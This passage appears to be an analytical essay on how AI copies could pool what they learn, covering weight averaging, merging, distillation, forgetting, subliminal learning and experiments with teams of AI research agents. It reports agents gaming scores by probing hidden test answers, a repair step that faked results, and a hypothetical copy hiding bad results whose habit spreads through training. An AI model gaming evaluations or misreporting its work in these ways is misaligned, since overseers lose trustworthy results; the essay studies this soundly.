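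Researchers disagree about whether larger open-source teams are less productive per developer. Scholtes and colleagues found in 2016 that output per developer fell with team size in 58 large projects. According to *Analysing Time-Stamped Co-Editing Networks in Software Development Teams using git2net* (2019), the loss was larger in projects where growth led more developers to edit each other's code, which suggests that coordination was part of the cause. But Sornette and colleagues had found that output grew faster than team size in 104 of 164 projects. In *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2016), Maillart and Sornette argued that this result holds for teams of up to about 30 to 50 developers and that Scholtes and colleagues had chosen to study larger projects.

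Gut and Goldman (2024), in *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, tested that explanation by applying each team's method to the other's projects. The choice of projects explained only part of the disagreement, and the methods of measurement seemed to matter more. Sornette's team had apparently discarded every period in which the relationship between team size and output wasn't statistically strong, which removed the periods when extra developers added almost nothing. The opposing result depended heavily on the first few days of each project. Hoess, Paradis and colleagues (2025), in *Oops!... I did it again*, repeated three influential studies of software projects with four different data-extraction tools, and the choice of tool changed the overall conclusion of one study.

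Evidence from other projects suggests that small teams can become more productive as they grow. Gut and Goldman describe work by Murić and colleagues on projects with fewer than 20 contributors, in which output grew faster than team size, though less so above ten people. Those teams were most productive when a few developers did most of the work. For larger teams, the evidence mostly points to a loss of productivity. In company data, Lavazza and colleagues, whose work Gut and Goldman also summarise, usually couldn't detect an effect in either direction.

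Brooks's original claim about late projects has weak support. QSM's *An Empirical Examination of Brooks' Law*, based on the consulting firm's own project records, found that large projects with large teams did not take notably longer than average, although they cost more and had lower quality. A critic in Communications of the ACM (2019) objected that people often apply the law to staffing in general, when Brooks was writing only about projects already behind schedule. Brooks himself called the law an "outrageous oversimplification", but McConnell notes in *Brooks' Law Repealed?* (1999) that twenty years later Brooks still considered it the best first guess.

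### A bound on the time copying could save

Suppose that a research group spends a share $f$ of its labour on training newcomers, communicating and duplicating work, and the remaining $1-f$ on useful research. If copying removed all of the overhead and the researchers spent the time on equally useful research, output would rise by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1-f}$$

This is the same arithmetic as for skipping wasted experiments. At 30% overhead, the factor is 1.43, and at 50% it is 2.

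Actual savings would be smaller because copies would still have to read each other's logs, some conversations between researchers produce ideas, and repeating an experiment can reveal that the first result was wrong. The bound also applies to labour, not to the pace of research. In the earlier example with a thousand times the labour and a fixed supply of chips, making each researcher 1.43 times as productive would increase the number of experiments by only about 7%. Part of that gain would overlap with a milder parallelization penalty.

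Good figures for $f$ in research laboratories are scarce, so 30% and 50% are only illustrations. *Tolerated Organizational Forgetting in the U.S. Air Force* (Lee, 2024) cites a claim that workers can spend up to 25% of the day looking for information when their organisation has lost knowledge. Eliminating that search time would raise output by at most a third, but the figure is for a bad case in office work and may not apply to researchers.

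The share also depends on group size. If output per person falls by 22% to 30% with every doubling, as in the open-source projects, a group of 1,000 produces only 9% to 19% as much per person as a group of ten. Removing the whole loss would then multiply the large group's output by 5 to 11. This probably overstates the gain, since part of the loss may come from larger groups having less active contributors. Even so, a figure for $f$ from a small laboratory would be a poor guide to a workforce of a million AI researchers.

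The bound leaves out gains that don't come from saving time. Copies could have knowledge that no human team could hold at once. A copy that understands chip design, statistics and every part of a company's code may see a connection that three specialists would miss however long they talked. The studies of factories and patents don't show how often this would happen, because no human organisation has had such workers.

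Better retention could also make work more productive, even if it freed no time from meetings or training. At Benkard's rate of forgetting, a factory that builds planes at a steady pace for ten years has experience equal to about 25 months of output. If it forgot nothing, it would have 120 months' worth, and its learning curve implies that each plane would take 63% less labour. AI copies don't resign or retire, though their lessons can still go out of date.

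Pooling could add even more. If ten identical factories shared all their experience, each would have ten times as much to learn from and, by the same curve, would produce about 4.3 times as much per hour. If each could use only a tenth of the others' experience, it would produce 1.5 times as much. Researchers should gain less than this because they seldom repeat a task as exactly as aircraft workers do. With an exponent of 0.3, the illustrative value used earlier for research taste, perfect pooling among ten groups would double the value of each experiment, and using a tenth of the other groups' experience would raise it by about 21%.

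## Experiments on combining skills in model weights

Perfect pooling would put each copy's lessons into all the others' weights without delay or loss. Researchers have tested several ways to approximate this by combining the copies' weights. It is easiest when the copies have trained separately for only minutes or hours.

### Training in parallel with little contact

Averaging inside an ordinary training cluster shares learning almost instantly, but the groups of chips have to exchange corrections for billions of weights at every step, and one slow or broken chip can delay all the others.

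*DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) showed that copies can train together with much less communication. Each copy trains alone for a set number of steps. A program then averages the changes in their weights, adds momentum from earlier rounds, and sends the updated weights to every copy. Eight copies trained this way performed as well as copies in constant communication, while exchanging 500 times less data. The method also worked well when the copies trained on different kinds of text.

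*Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) tested how training with several copies that communicate every 30 steps affects models of different sizes. Training with eight copies raised the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, by 3.9% in a model with 35 million weights but by only 1.1% in one with 2.4 billion.

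These differences in loss correspond to much larger differences in training computation, because loss falls slowly as computation increases. By the paper's scaling formula, cutting training computation by about 55% would raise loss by 3.9%, and cutting it by about 20% would raise loss by 1.1%. With four copies and 10 billion weights, the loss was 0.29% higher, equivalent to a cut of 6%. Two copies of the 10-billion-weight model did slightly better than standard training. But so did a single copy with the same momentum step, so the improvement didn't come from splitting the work.

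Copies can also go a long time without contact. Charles and colleagues tried gaps of up to 300 steps. The loss rose with longer gaps, though less in larger models. They assume that one step takes 26 seconds for a model with 405 billion weights, so 300 steps would take more than two hours. In their simulation, the network speed needed to keep that model's chips busy half the time fell from 126.5 gigabits a second to 0.7.

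In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues at Google (2026) trained a 5-billion-weight model as eight copies that didn't have to wait for one another. Each copy reported to a central program whenever it was ready. In a simulation of the breakdowns expected among 1.2 million chips, the system did useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for standard training. The average scores on text tests were almost the same (69.8 and 69.7).

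One of their experiments suggests that sharing works better with a brief pause between updates than at the fastest possible speed. The copies ran on a mixture of faster and slower chips. When the central program updated the shared weights as soon as any one copy reported, the average text score was 51.4 and the image score was 25.7. When it waited for all eight copies, the scores were 54.4 and 37.6. Pausing briefly so that several copies could report together gave scores of 55.3 and 37.0 without leaving any chips idle.

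### What the millionth copy adds

These experiments used at most 16 copies, far fewer than the million in some forecasts. The critical batch size gives an idea of how much a million could contribute to one update. The usual relation is

$$S = S_{\min}\left(1 + \frac{B_{\text{crit}}}{B}\right)$$

where $S$ is the number of updates a model needs to reach a given level of skill, $B$ is the amount of data in each update, and $S_{\min}$ is the number of updates it would need with unlimited data in each. When $B$ equals the critical batch size $B_{\text{crit}}$, training takes twice the minimum number of updates. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018) defines the critical batch size as the point at which computing efficiency drops to half its best value. Measured values ranged from 20 examples for a small image model to more than 10 million for other tasks.

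The limit exists because a correction computed from a few examples is partly noise. Averaging over more examples reduces the noise, but once the right direction is clear, further examples add little. The next direction depends on the model's updated weights, so it can't be computed until the current step is taken.

The report on the Chinese model *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives a batch size of up to 94.4 million tokens, which is a rough guide to how much data a frontier developer finds useful in one update. If each copy's experience came to 730,000 tokens a day, about 129 copies would fill that batch in a day. If 94.4 million tokens were the critical batch size, 129 copies would need twice the minimum number of updates, a thousand would need 1.13 times the minimum, and a million would need 1.0001 times. Going from a thousand copies to a million would therefore save only 11% of the updates.

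*Scaling Law for Language Models Training Considering Batch Size* (2024) gives an equivalent formula for progress in a single update. With $N$ copies, each supplying a day's experience, the update achieves a share

$$\frac{N}{N + 129}$$

of the progress that unlimited data would allow. The first copy contributes 0.77% of the maximum. The millionth contributes about 60 million times less than the first.

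The company could split a million copies' daily experience into about 7,700 batches of DeepSeek's size and train the model on them one after another. But if each update took 20 seconds, as Charles and colleagues assume for a model with 671 billion weights, training on one day's experience would take 43 hours. The backlog would grow every day unless the company discarded nearly half of the experience or made the updates faster.

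The critical batch size could also be much larger for copies at work than for a model reading the web. It grows when examples call for different corrections, which they would if the copies did very different jobs. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) found that it also grew as training progressed in a small language model. If the critical batch size were a thousand times DeepSeek's batch, a million copies would achieve 89% of the maximum progress, and the millionth would contribute 1/76 as much as the first. Returns from adding copies would still diminish, but more slowly.

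### Merging specialists

Copies that have trained for weeks on different subjects are a harder case. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) describes five specialists built from the same model, each the best in its own subject and behind the others elsewhere. Weight merging tries to combine such models without further training. Its basic idea is to represent each skill as a task vector, which is the difference between the specialist's weights $\theta_i$ and the weights $\theta_0$ of the original model. An engineer then adds the task vectors to the original:

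$$\tau_i = \theta_i - \theta_0, \qquad \theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + \alpha\sum_i \tau_i$$

The number $\alpha$ sets how strongly to apply the changes. With two specialists, an $\alpha$ of 0.5 averages their weights and an $\alpha$ of 1 adds both changes in full.

Suppose a model has only three weights, and one specialist copy has learned to debug training runs while another has learned to analyse statistics. The third weight has to increase for debugging but decrease for statistics.

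| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change learned for debugging | +0.4 | 0 | +0.3 |
| Change learned for statistics | 0 | +0.6 | −0.2 |
| Merged by averaging | +0.2 | +0.3 | +0.05 |
| Merged by adding | +0.4 | +0.6 | +0.1 |
| Merged by TIES | +0.4 | +0.6 | +0.3 |

Averaging halves the changes to weights that only one skill changes. Adding keeps those changes in full, but it gives the third weight only a third of the increase that debugging needs, while statistics needs that weight to decrease. TIES, which *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) compares with other methods, first discards very small changes. For each remaining weight, it then chooses the direction with the larger total change and combines only the changes in that direction. In this example, TIES keeps all of the changes for debugging but drops the change to the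 third weight for statistics.

A newer method takes account of how much each specialist uses a weight. *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026) looks for the single set of weights whose outputs come closest, layer by layer, to those of all the specialists on their own answers. For one layer, the solution is

$$W = \Big(\sum_i W_i C_i\Big)\Big(\sum_i C_i\Big)^{-1}$$

where $W_i$ is specialist $i$'s weights in that layer and $C_i$ summarises the inputs that the layer receives while the specialist reads its answers. If the debugging model uses the third weight nine times as heavily as the statistics model, the merged change is (9 × 0.3 − 1 × 0.2) ÷ 10, or +0.25. Debugging keeps most of its change, and statistics loses little because it hardly uses that weight. The method needs only a few hundred answers from each specialist. Its merged model came close to both of its sources and was more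 accurate on average than either.

Merging seems to get easier as models grow. In *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025), the average loss after merging nine specialists fell from 0.739 for models with half a billion weights to 0.430 for models with 32 billion. This comparison is weak evidence by itself, because larger models predict text better even without merging. But larger models also needed fewer specialists to get close to the lowest loss merging could achieve. Merging five specialists provided at least 85% of the benefit, and merging six provided at least 90%. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that merged models keep their skills most reliably when the sources are of similar size and their tasks are related.

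Simple merging recovers much less of the specialists' gains when they have drifted far from their common starting model. Much of the earlier research used specialists that had stayed close to it, and simple merging recovered most of their gains. *Branch and Consolidate* (Liang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested six specialists trained with both large-scale supervised fine-tuning, which means learning from written examples, and reinforcement learning. In their own subjects, the specialists scored an average of 3.6 points higher than their common starting model. Averaging all their weights recovered only 24.1% of that gain, adding task vectors recovered 37.1%, and TIES recovered 42.3%.

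This result suggests that fine-tunes can be combined while the copies stay close together. Once the copies had trained heavily on different subjects, the methods in this test lost more than half of what the specialists had gained.

### Teaching one model from many specialists

Distillation can recover much more. In the version that has spread since early 2026, the student answers questions and learns from the probabilities a teacher assigns to those answers. This is the method Tang and Yang tested, except that the teacher for each question is now the specialist in its subject. Developers could instead train the student on the specialists' finished answers. But then the student gets no guidance on how to continue after its own mistakes, as *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) points out, and mistakes build on each other.

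DeepSeek's recent models illustrate the change. For V3.2, specialists wrote training examples for the final model, which ended up only slightly behind them, and further reinforcement learning closed the gap. For V4 the company replaced that last stage with distillation from more than ten specialists. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_i w_i\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i}\right)$$

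where $\pi_\theta$ stands for the student's probabilities, $\pi_{E_i}$ for those of specialist $i$, and $w_i$ for the importance of that specialist. The term $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the reverse KL divergence, the measure that transferred skills well and facts poorly in Tang and Yang's experiments. The *DeepSeek-V4* report presents distillation as a way around the loss of performance that often comes with merging weights.

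Other developers now use similar methods. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model that learned from seven specialist models, and Solar Open 2 learned from twelve, each with 250 billion weights. The twelve don't all fit on the chips at once, so the training system loads them one at a time.

The Chinese company Xiaomi published some of the most useful results. Its *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) compares the student with the best available teacher on twelve tests, including these seven:

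| Test | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| Competition mathematics (HMMT) | 76.9 | 82.6 | 84.4 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| Fixing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| Using tools to serve customers (Tau2-Bench) | 75.9 | 79.6 | 80.3 |
| Finding facts on the web (BrowseComp) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
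| Creative writing (Arena-Hard) | 90.1 | 90.1 | 86.2 |

The student beat the best teacher on eight of the twelve tests. The best teacher was a separate specialist on seven tests, and across those the student gained 91% of the points it would have gained by matching the specialists exactly. Nearly all the shortfall was in web research, where it gained less than a third of the points that matching the specialist would have added. That specialist had learned through supervised fine-tuning and the other six through reinforcement learning, so it may have drifted further from the student. The student also lost 3.9 points in creative writing, where no specialist was better than the student itself.

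Drift also hurt distillation in the tests by Liang and colleagues. A simple version of distillation recovered only 30.0% of their specialists' gains, less than TIES, and made the model worse at business tasks with tools. The best earlier method recovered 79.8%.

Their own recipe reached 97.0%. It still uses merging, since the student starts from an average of all the models' weights. Most practice questions are ones that a specialist had answered correctly and the original model had not. Each specialist counts equally in training, however long its answers are, and a frozen copy of the averaged model is an extra teacher that keeps the student from moving too far from that starting point. A short final stage focuses on the skills that still lag. In that stage, general reasoning rose from 76.8 to 78.9 while reasoning about the company's own field fell from 69.7 to 68.8, so the skills were still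 competing for the same weights.

The main run took 164 updates with 256 new questions each, or about 42,000 questions, which is tiny compared with the original training of a large model. Many of the tests were internal to the video company Kuaishou, so they are hard to check. But an open experiment with five specialists and a model with 4 billion weights gave a similar result of 97.5%.

A student can score well on the specialists' own subjects without learning everything they could do. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, built a small model that could solve arithmetic problems with up to 10 steps. They trained a teacher on problems with 11 to 14 steps, and a student then learned from the teacher on the same problems. The student achieved 93% to 96% of the teacher's improvement on those problems, but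 only 76% to 86% on problems with 15 to 17 steps, which neither had practised.

Combining skills was harder still. Wang and colleagues taught 8-billion-weight models pairs of skills, such as programming and reading long documents, with a separate teacher for each skill. The students improved at the separate skills, but on tasks that needed both they scored 18% to 24% below the best teacher. The student trained in programming and long reading did not improve at programming with long documents.

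One of the main attractions of pooling for AI research is a copy that can connect several fields, but these students had the separate skills and still couldn't combine them well. The models were small and the training data narrow, so a large developer with broader data would probably do better. Practice on combined tasks might also help, but the developer would have to know in advance which combinations will be useful.

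### Forgetting

Training a model on new skills can erase older ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. This limits any plan to keep training a model on what its copies learn.

*RL's Razor* (2025) compares dozens of models trained on new tasks with supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. For the same improvement on the new task, reinforcement learning caused less forgetting of earlier abilities. The best predictor of forgetting was how far training had moved the model's outputs from those of the original model. In mathematics, even small gains from supervised fine-tuning came with a sharp drop in earlier abilities.

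Studies from 2026 mostly support this result. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), a 3-billion-weight model learned faster through supervised fine-tuning on science questions but forgot more. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) reports very little forgetting in robot-control models that learned one task after another through reinforcement learning. Forgetting returned when supervised fine-tuning replaced reinforcement learning, or when any other part of the method was removed. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) reviews several ways to make supervised training less disruptive, most of which use answers close to what the model would have written itself.

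However, reinforcement learning doesn't prevent forgetting, which *TSRL* (2026) still treats as a practical concern for training agents. Wang and colleagues trained models on narrow sets of mathematics problems and then tested them on harder competitions. Three specialists trained through reinforcement learning scored an average of 11.4 points lower than the original model, and students that learned from those specialists scored 8.6 points lower. Students of a much stronger teacher still scored 3 points lower, even though that teacher did better than the original model on the competitions.

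The losses disappeared when Wang and colleagues used both stronger teachers and broader data. In a separate experiment, adding practice that preserved the original model's behaviour raised scores on five of eight tests outside the training material but slightly weakened the new skill. These results suggest that developers can reduce forgetting by using part of each update to practise old skills, though this leaves less room for new lessons.

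Small losses would add up if updates were frequent. If a model learned from its copies every night and each update erased just 0.14% of its old skills, it would lose them as fast as Lockheed's factory lost experience. Unlike Lockheed, though, a developer can save the old weights and use them as a teacher when an old skill fades.

### Traits that spread unnoticed

Sharing can also transfer things that nobody meant to teach. Cloud and colleagues described this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. In one experiment, they told a model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a second copy of the model on those numbers, which contained no reference to cats. The second copy became more likely to choose cats when asked for its favourite animal.

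The effect generally did not occur when the two models had different bases. A plausible explanation is that the weights that make a model fond of cats also slightly influence which numbers it writes. A student with the same base can imitate those numbers most easily by changing its weights in the same way, whereas a student with a different base would need different changes.

According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), researchers have found the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and in two smaller open models. The paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. If so, developers could avoid much of the problem by updating all the weights. But OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so it is hard to know whether LoRA explains the results for its models.

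Later research suggests that the transfer isn't very precise. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), student models often picked up related traits along with the teacher's own. Similar traits tended to strengthen together early in training and diverge later.

For AI copies that share a base, this means inspecting the training data isn't enough. Suppose one copy learns to make experiments look successful by dropping bad results. Even if a developer removed every record in which it did so, training on the rest of its work might still pass on the habit. One such copy among a million would probably have little effect, since the other copies' data would dilute its own. The danger is greater if many copies learn the habit from the same faulty reward, or if a copy with the habit is the only source of training data on its subject. The developer would then have to test how the updated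 model behaves before releasing it, which adds delay.

Using models with different bases would reduce the risk, but companies that want to merge weights need copies with a common origin.

### How close this comes to instant, lossless sharing

Duplicating a model is lossless and nearly instant, but it doesn't combine what different copies have learned. Frequent averaging inside a training run comes closest to combining skills instantly and without loss. It takes seconds to hours, and large models lose little quality as long as the copies' weights never move far apart. Merging finished specialists is fast but can lose most of their gains if their weights have drifted apart. Distillation keeps nearly all the gains on the tasks the specialists practised, but it can't begin until they are ready and takes another training run.

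The difference between merging and distillation would be noticeable in a takeoff model. In the earlier equation for research taste, with the same illustrative exponent of 0.3, taste would improve by 28% if the share of lessons that survive transfer rose from 42% to 97%. This calculation is generous to both methods because it treats gains on tests as lessons about research, and such gains are weak evidence that a copy has become better at choosing experiments.

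The losses would also compound in a large company. A company with a thousand specialists would need four rounds to combine them six at a time, as in the tests by Liang and colleagues. If every round recovered the same share of the gains as in those tests, distillation would keep 89% of what the specialists had learned and TIES would keep 3%. The company would also have to wait for four training runs in a row, while the specialists went on learning things the combined model didn't know.

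## Experiments with AI research agents that share findings

AI agents can share written findings without a training run. Several groups of researchers have set teams of agents to work on one problem and let them share results as they went. The best-known of these experiments, which Anthropic published in April 2026, is impressive as automated research but provides little evidence about what the sharing added.

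### Nine agents on one problem

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 an open problem in AI safety, which is how to train a strong model when the only available teacher is a weaker one. The problem stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Here the strong model had 4 billion weights and its teacher had half a billion, and the task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. The score was the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

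$$\text{PGR} = \frac{A_{\text{student}} - A_{\text{teacher}}}{A_{\text{ceiling}} - A_{\text{teacher}}}$$

where $A$ is accuracy on test questions and the ceiling is what the strong model achieves after training on correct answers. If the teacher gets 60% right and the ceiling is 80%, a student that gets 70% right has a PGR of 0.5.

Each agent worked in its own sandbox, an isolated workspace where it could write code and train models. It could also post findings to a shared forum, upload and download code, and send predictions to a server that returned a score. Two of the researchers had already spent seven days tuning four earlier methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, after a combined 800 hours of work. This cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

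The comparison somewhat favors the agents. They started with the researchers' code for the earlier methods, and if the researchers worked eight-hour days, the agents worked about seven times as many hours. The agents could also submit unlimited answers, so they could tune their methods to the test.

They did best when the researchers gave each one a different starting direction, even a vague one such as reweighting the training data. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine agents without assigned directions reached almost three times the human score, which would be a little under 0.7. Wen and colleagues tracked the variety of ideas by sorting them into eleven families and calculating the entropy

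$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of agents working on family $i$. Nine agents in nine different families would have an entropy of 3.2 bits, and nine in the same family would have none. Without assigned directions, the entropy soon collapsed as the agents crowded into a few families, such as training the strong model on its own predictions. Both teams used the forum, so this result can't show whether the agents converged because they read each other's posts or because they were copies with the same habits. *Athanor* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a team of agents that ran 500 jobs to turn a raw language model into a general assistant. The agents made progress as a team but settled early on one recipe.

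The findings transferred unevenly. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics but 0.47 on coding, where the second-best method made the strong model worse. The researchers tried one of the agents' leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, and it improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They suspect that the signal they extracted from the larger model was too weak, and they add that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of particular datasets and models. Anthropic describes the tested method as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues give its PGR as 0.78, so the method that scored 0.97 may never have been tested on the production system.

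The agents also found ways to cheat that the researchers had not predicted. On mathematics problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the teacher. On coding problems, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. Some worked out hidden test answers by changing one prediction and checking whether the score rose. The researchers disqualified the cheating they detected, but a shared forum could spread such a trick to the whole team as easily as a real discovery.

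The researchers compared three ways of giving agents access to the findings during development. Copying every finding into each agent's sandbox worked better than either of two remote search tools, because agents could come across results they wouldn't have known to search for. This suggests that the agents did use one another's findings. But every condition included sharing, so the study can't show how far nine agents would have got without a forum.

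### Taking the sharing away

To measure what sharing adds, researchers need a control group of equally capable agents that have the same resources but cannot communicate with each other. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) gave teams of identical agents the same instructions and a shared log, with no manager or assigned roles. They compared each team with the best result from the same number of agents working separately.

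On ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules players have to discover, five Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents that shared findings solved 8.0% of games, compared with 2.2% for the best of five separate agents. It would take 33 separate agents to match the team, and they would produce 4.9 times as much text. Three sharing agents were equivalent to 13 separate ones. The advantage of sharing therefore grew with team size, as the argument for pooling predicts.

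However, most of the gain came from a few games. On one of them, 64 agents working alone never succeeded, but teams of five succeeded in 65% of trials. Most of the other games were too hard for Sonnet 4.6 with or without help, while newer models such as GPT-6 Astra solve the test easily. Sharing may help most with problems near the limit of what a single copy can do, so the gain measured on one model is a poor guide to the gain for its successor.

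A second task was closer to AI research. Four GPT-5.6 Sol agents had 96 hours to build the smallest program that could recognise handwritten digits with at least 99.4% accuracy. The sharing team got it down to 1,957 bytes. The best program from four separate agents was 3,160 bytes, and the best human solution known to Park and colleagues was 2,461. One agent on the sharing team had abandoned a failing approach and designed a network that used the same small layer nine times. The other three adopted the design within ten minutes and began shrinking different parts of it. Much later, an agent whose own version had fallen behind combined part of it with a teammate's work, which led to the final program. Agents working separately could have found any one of these ideas, but they couldn't have combined ideas found by different agents.

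Sharing findings slows agents down at first. In the digit task, the team trailed the separate agents for about the first hour. In the puzzle games, separate agents were ahead until each had written about 400,000 tokens. When five sharing agents had to split one agent's usual allowance of moves on two of the games, they did worse than a single agent. To benefit from sharing, agents also need a reliable way to tell good results from bad ones. On a set of computer tasks without dependable scores along the way, two sharing agents did no better than two separate ones. Choosing what to research is more like those tasks than like the digit task, because the results are slow and noisy.

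The comparison looks less favourable when the number of experiments is fixed. *AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) used a task based on Karpathy's autoresearch, a program in which one agent repeatedly edits the code that trains a small language model and keeps the changes that help. Each experiment is a five-minute training run on one chip, and the score measures how badly the model predicts text. With 50 runs, a team of nine sharing agents lowered the score from 0.998 to 0.9777, while six agents with no contact reached only 0.9833. The sharing team therefore made about 38% more progress, although it also had three agents whose only job was to analyse results and propose experiments. Five of the six agents without contact separately discovered the same first improvement, and duplicates of this kind took up about a third of their runs.

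But a single agent with all 50 runs reached 0.9790. Three repeat runs of the full team ended between 0.9777 and 0.9795, so the single agent did about as well as a typical team. Here sharing mostly made up for the harm done by dividing the experiments among several agents. Sharing didn't help when Gao and colleagues fixed the teams and their topics in advance. Agents that shared everything then ended at 0.9833, the same score as agents that shared nothing.

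The team's advantage appeared after the easy improvements were gone. Starting from 0.9777, the team found seven more improvements in 93 runs, while a single agent with the same list of failed ideas found none in 100. This was only one trial of each, but it fits the results of Park and colleagues, whose teams also pulled ahead as the separate agents ran out of ideas.

When each agent has its own chip, adding chips may help more if the agents share their findings. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, tested eight agents on 30 machine-learning competitions and measured where their entries would have ranked among human contestants. A central program stored every solution with its score and gave agents earlier solutions to improve or combine. After 72 hours, these agents ranked on average at the 76th percentile. Eight agents that started from scratch each time reached the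 65th, hardly better than one agent that could build on its own earlier work (the 63rd or 64th). But the agents that started from scratch couldn't build on their own earlier work either, so the gap between the two groups of eight exaggerates the effect of sharing between agents.

*Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of a system in which AI agents rewrite the program that controls their own tools and working methods. In one version, each new agent learns only from its own ancestors' attempts. In the other, two agents at a time pool their code changes, logs and failures, and each produces a successor. After 60 new agents in each version, the best agent with pooling fixed 71.0% of problems on a software test, against 56.7% without pooling. On a second programming test, with 40 new agents in each version, the scores were 88.3% and 68.3%. This is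 a large gain in the agents' ability to do later work, given that only two agents shared at a time. Part of the difference may come from the pooled method's own rule for choosing which agents to build on.

### What faster discovery costs

Sharing findings can save time without saving much money. In *AgentRxiv* (Schmidgall and Moor, 2025), agents wrote short research papers on how to prompt a small model to solve mathematics problems, and posted them to a server where later agents could read them. One automated laboratory wrote 40 papers in 51 hours for $92, and its best method raised the model's accuracy from 70.2% to 78.2%. When agents couldn't read the earlier papers, accuracy stalled at just under 74%.

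Three laboratories working at once and reading each other's papers reached 79.8% for $280. That is 1.6 percentage points more than the single laboratory, or eight questions on a 500-question test, for $188 more. The parallel laboratories improved much faster at first, reaching 76.2% after seven papers, where the single laboratory needed 23. At the average of 1.36 hours a paper, that is about 10 hours instead of 31. If the seven papers are each laboratory's own count, the three had written 21 between them, nearly as many as the single laboratory, so almost nothing was lost to parallel work at that stage. Later papers brought much less improvement per dollar.

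Some of the papers contained results that the agents had made up. When code failed, an automatic repair step sometimes deleted the method under test and left a program that printed plausible numbers. Schmidgall and Moor checked the code and output by hand before reporting any accuracy. A million copies would produce far too many results for people to check, and other agents would build on the false ones. Gao and colleagues dealt with a milder form of this problem. When an experiment showed a small improvement, agents had to repeat it with a different random seed before the team adopted the change. These repeat runs protect the shared record but use up experiments.

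### When a long memory gets in the way

Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* that extra lessons can do harm, contrary to the simple model of pooled experience, in which taste improves as the stock of lessons grows. On four problems, agents became more cautious as their records of past attempts lengthened. Early edits changed about 100 lines of code, while later ones changed only a few. On a task about speeding up a program for a simulated chip, single agents spent two-thirds of their money on turns in which they proposed nothing. One wrote that it had reached the practical limit at 1,710 steps, but a team later got the program down to 1,077.

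The remedy was to delete everything except the best solution so far and start again from it with an empty context. For one programming problem, Tan and colleagues took agents that had stopped improving and compared the two options:

| Agents | Gain with history kept | Cost | Gain with history deleted | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1.6% | $6.66 | 4.5% | $3.44 |
| Four separate agents | 1.9% | $27.51 | 7.0% | $13.97 |
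| Four sharing agents | 1.4% | $24.67 | 9.2% | $15.32 |

The agents that shared findings gained no more than the others while their histories were intact. They gained the most after the deletion, but results varied so much over three trials that the difference between 7.0% and 9.2% could be chance. The experiment therefore clearly shows a benefit from deleting the histories, but not from sharing.

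One case shows how starting fresh and sharing code can work together. A fresh agent tried a bold redesign of the chip program, but its first attempt was slower than the existing version. The agent then borrowed a small trick from a teammate's code, and the combination produced the largest improvement of that round. An agent with a long history would probably have kept to small changes, and an agent working alone might have given up on the redesign.

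Deleting the history mostly removes the record of failures, because the best solution still contains many of the agents' successful ideas. This is a problem for the hope that pooled notes will save experiments, which depends on that record. Agents may need a short, well-chosen list, kept separate from the full record of how each attempt went.

Carrying experience from one problem to the next has also had mixed effects. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) tested five agents on nine families of related research tasks and let them keep their code, hypotheses and procedures. On average, they found better solutions sooner with the same budget. Under two stricter comparisons, only Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept a substantial advantage. Agents evidently don't always use the lessons they save well, so a takeoff model that assumed every copy could make full use of the shared library would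 overstate the gain.

Better shared records could help agents avoid repeating work and try a wider range of ideas. *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (2026) argues that a memory shared across a whole run reduces redundant work, but that agents also need to propose more varied solutions. Zhang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, built a shared record to serve both purposes. It lists neglected lines of work, notes which results other agents have confirmed, and recommends experiments that differ from the current leading ones. Over nearly 12 days, 13 agents used it to combine what 141 existing models had learned into a new model of a different shape, without any training. They published 1,703 contributions, about 11 per agent per day, and closed 62% of the gap between their starting point and a small trained model.

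### How the gain changes with team size

Takeoff models need to know what happens as the number of researchers grows, and most of these experiments used fewer than ten agents. Gao and colleagues tried four team sizes on three tasks:

| Task | 2 agents | 4 agents | 9 agents | 14 agents |
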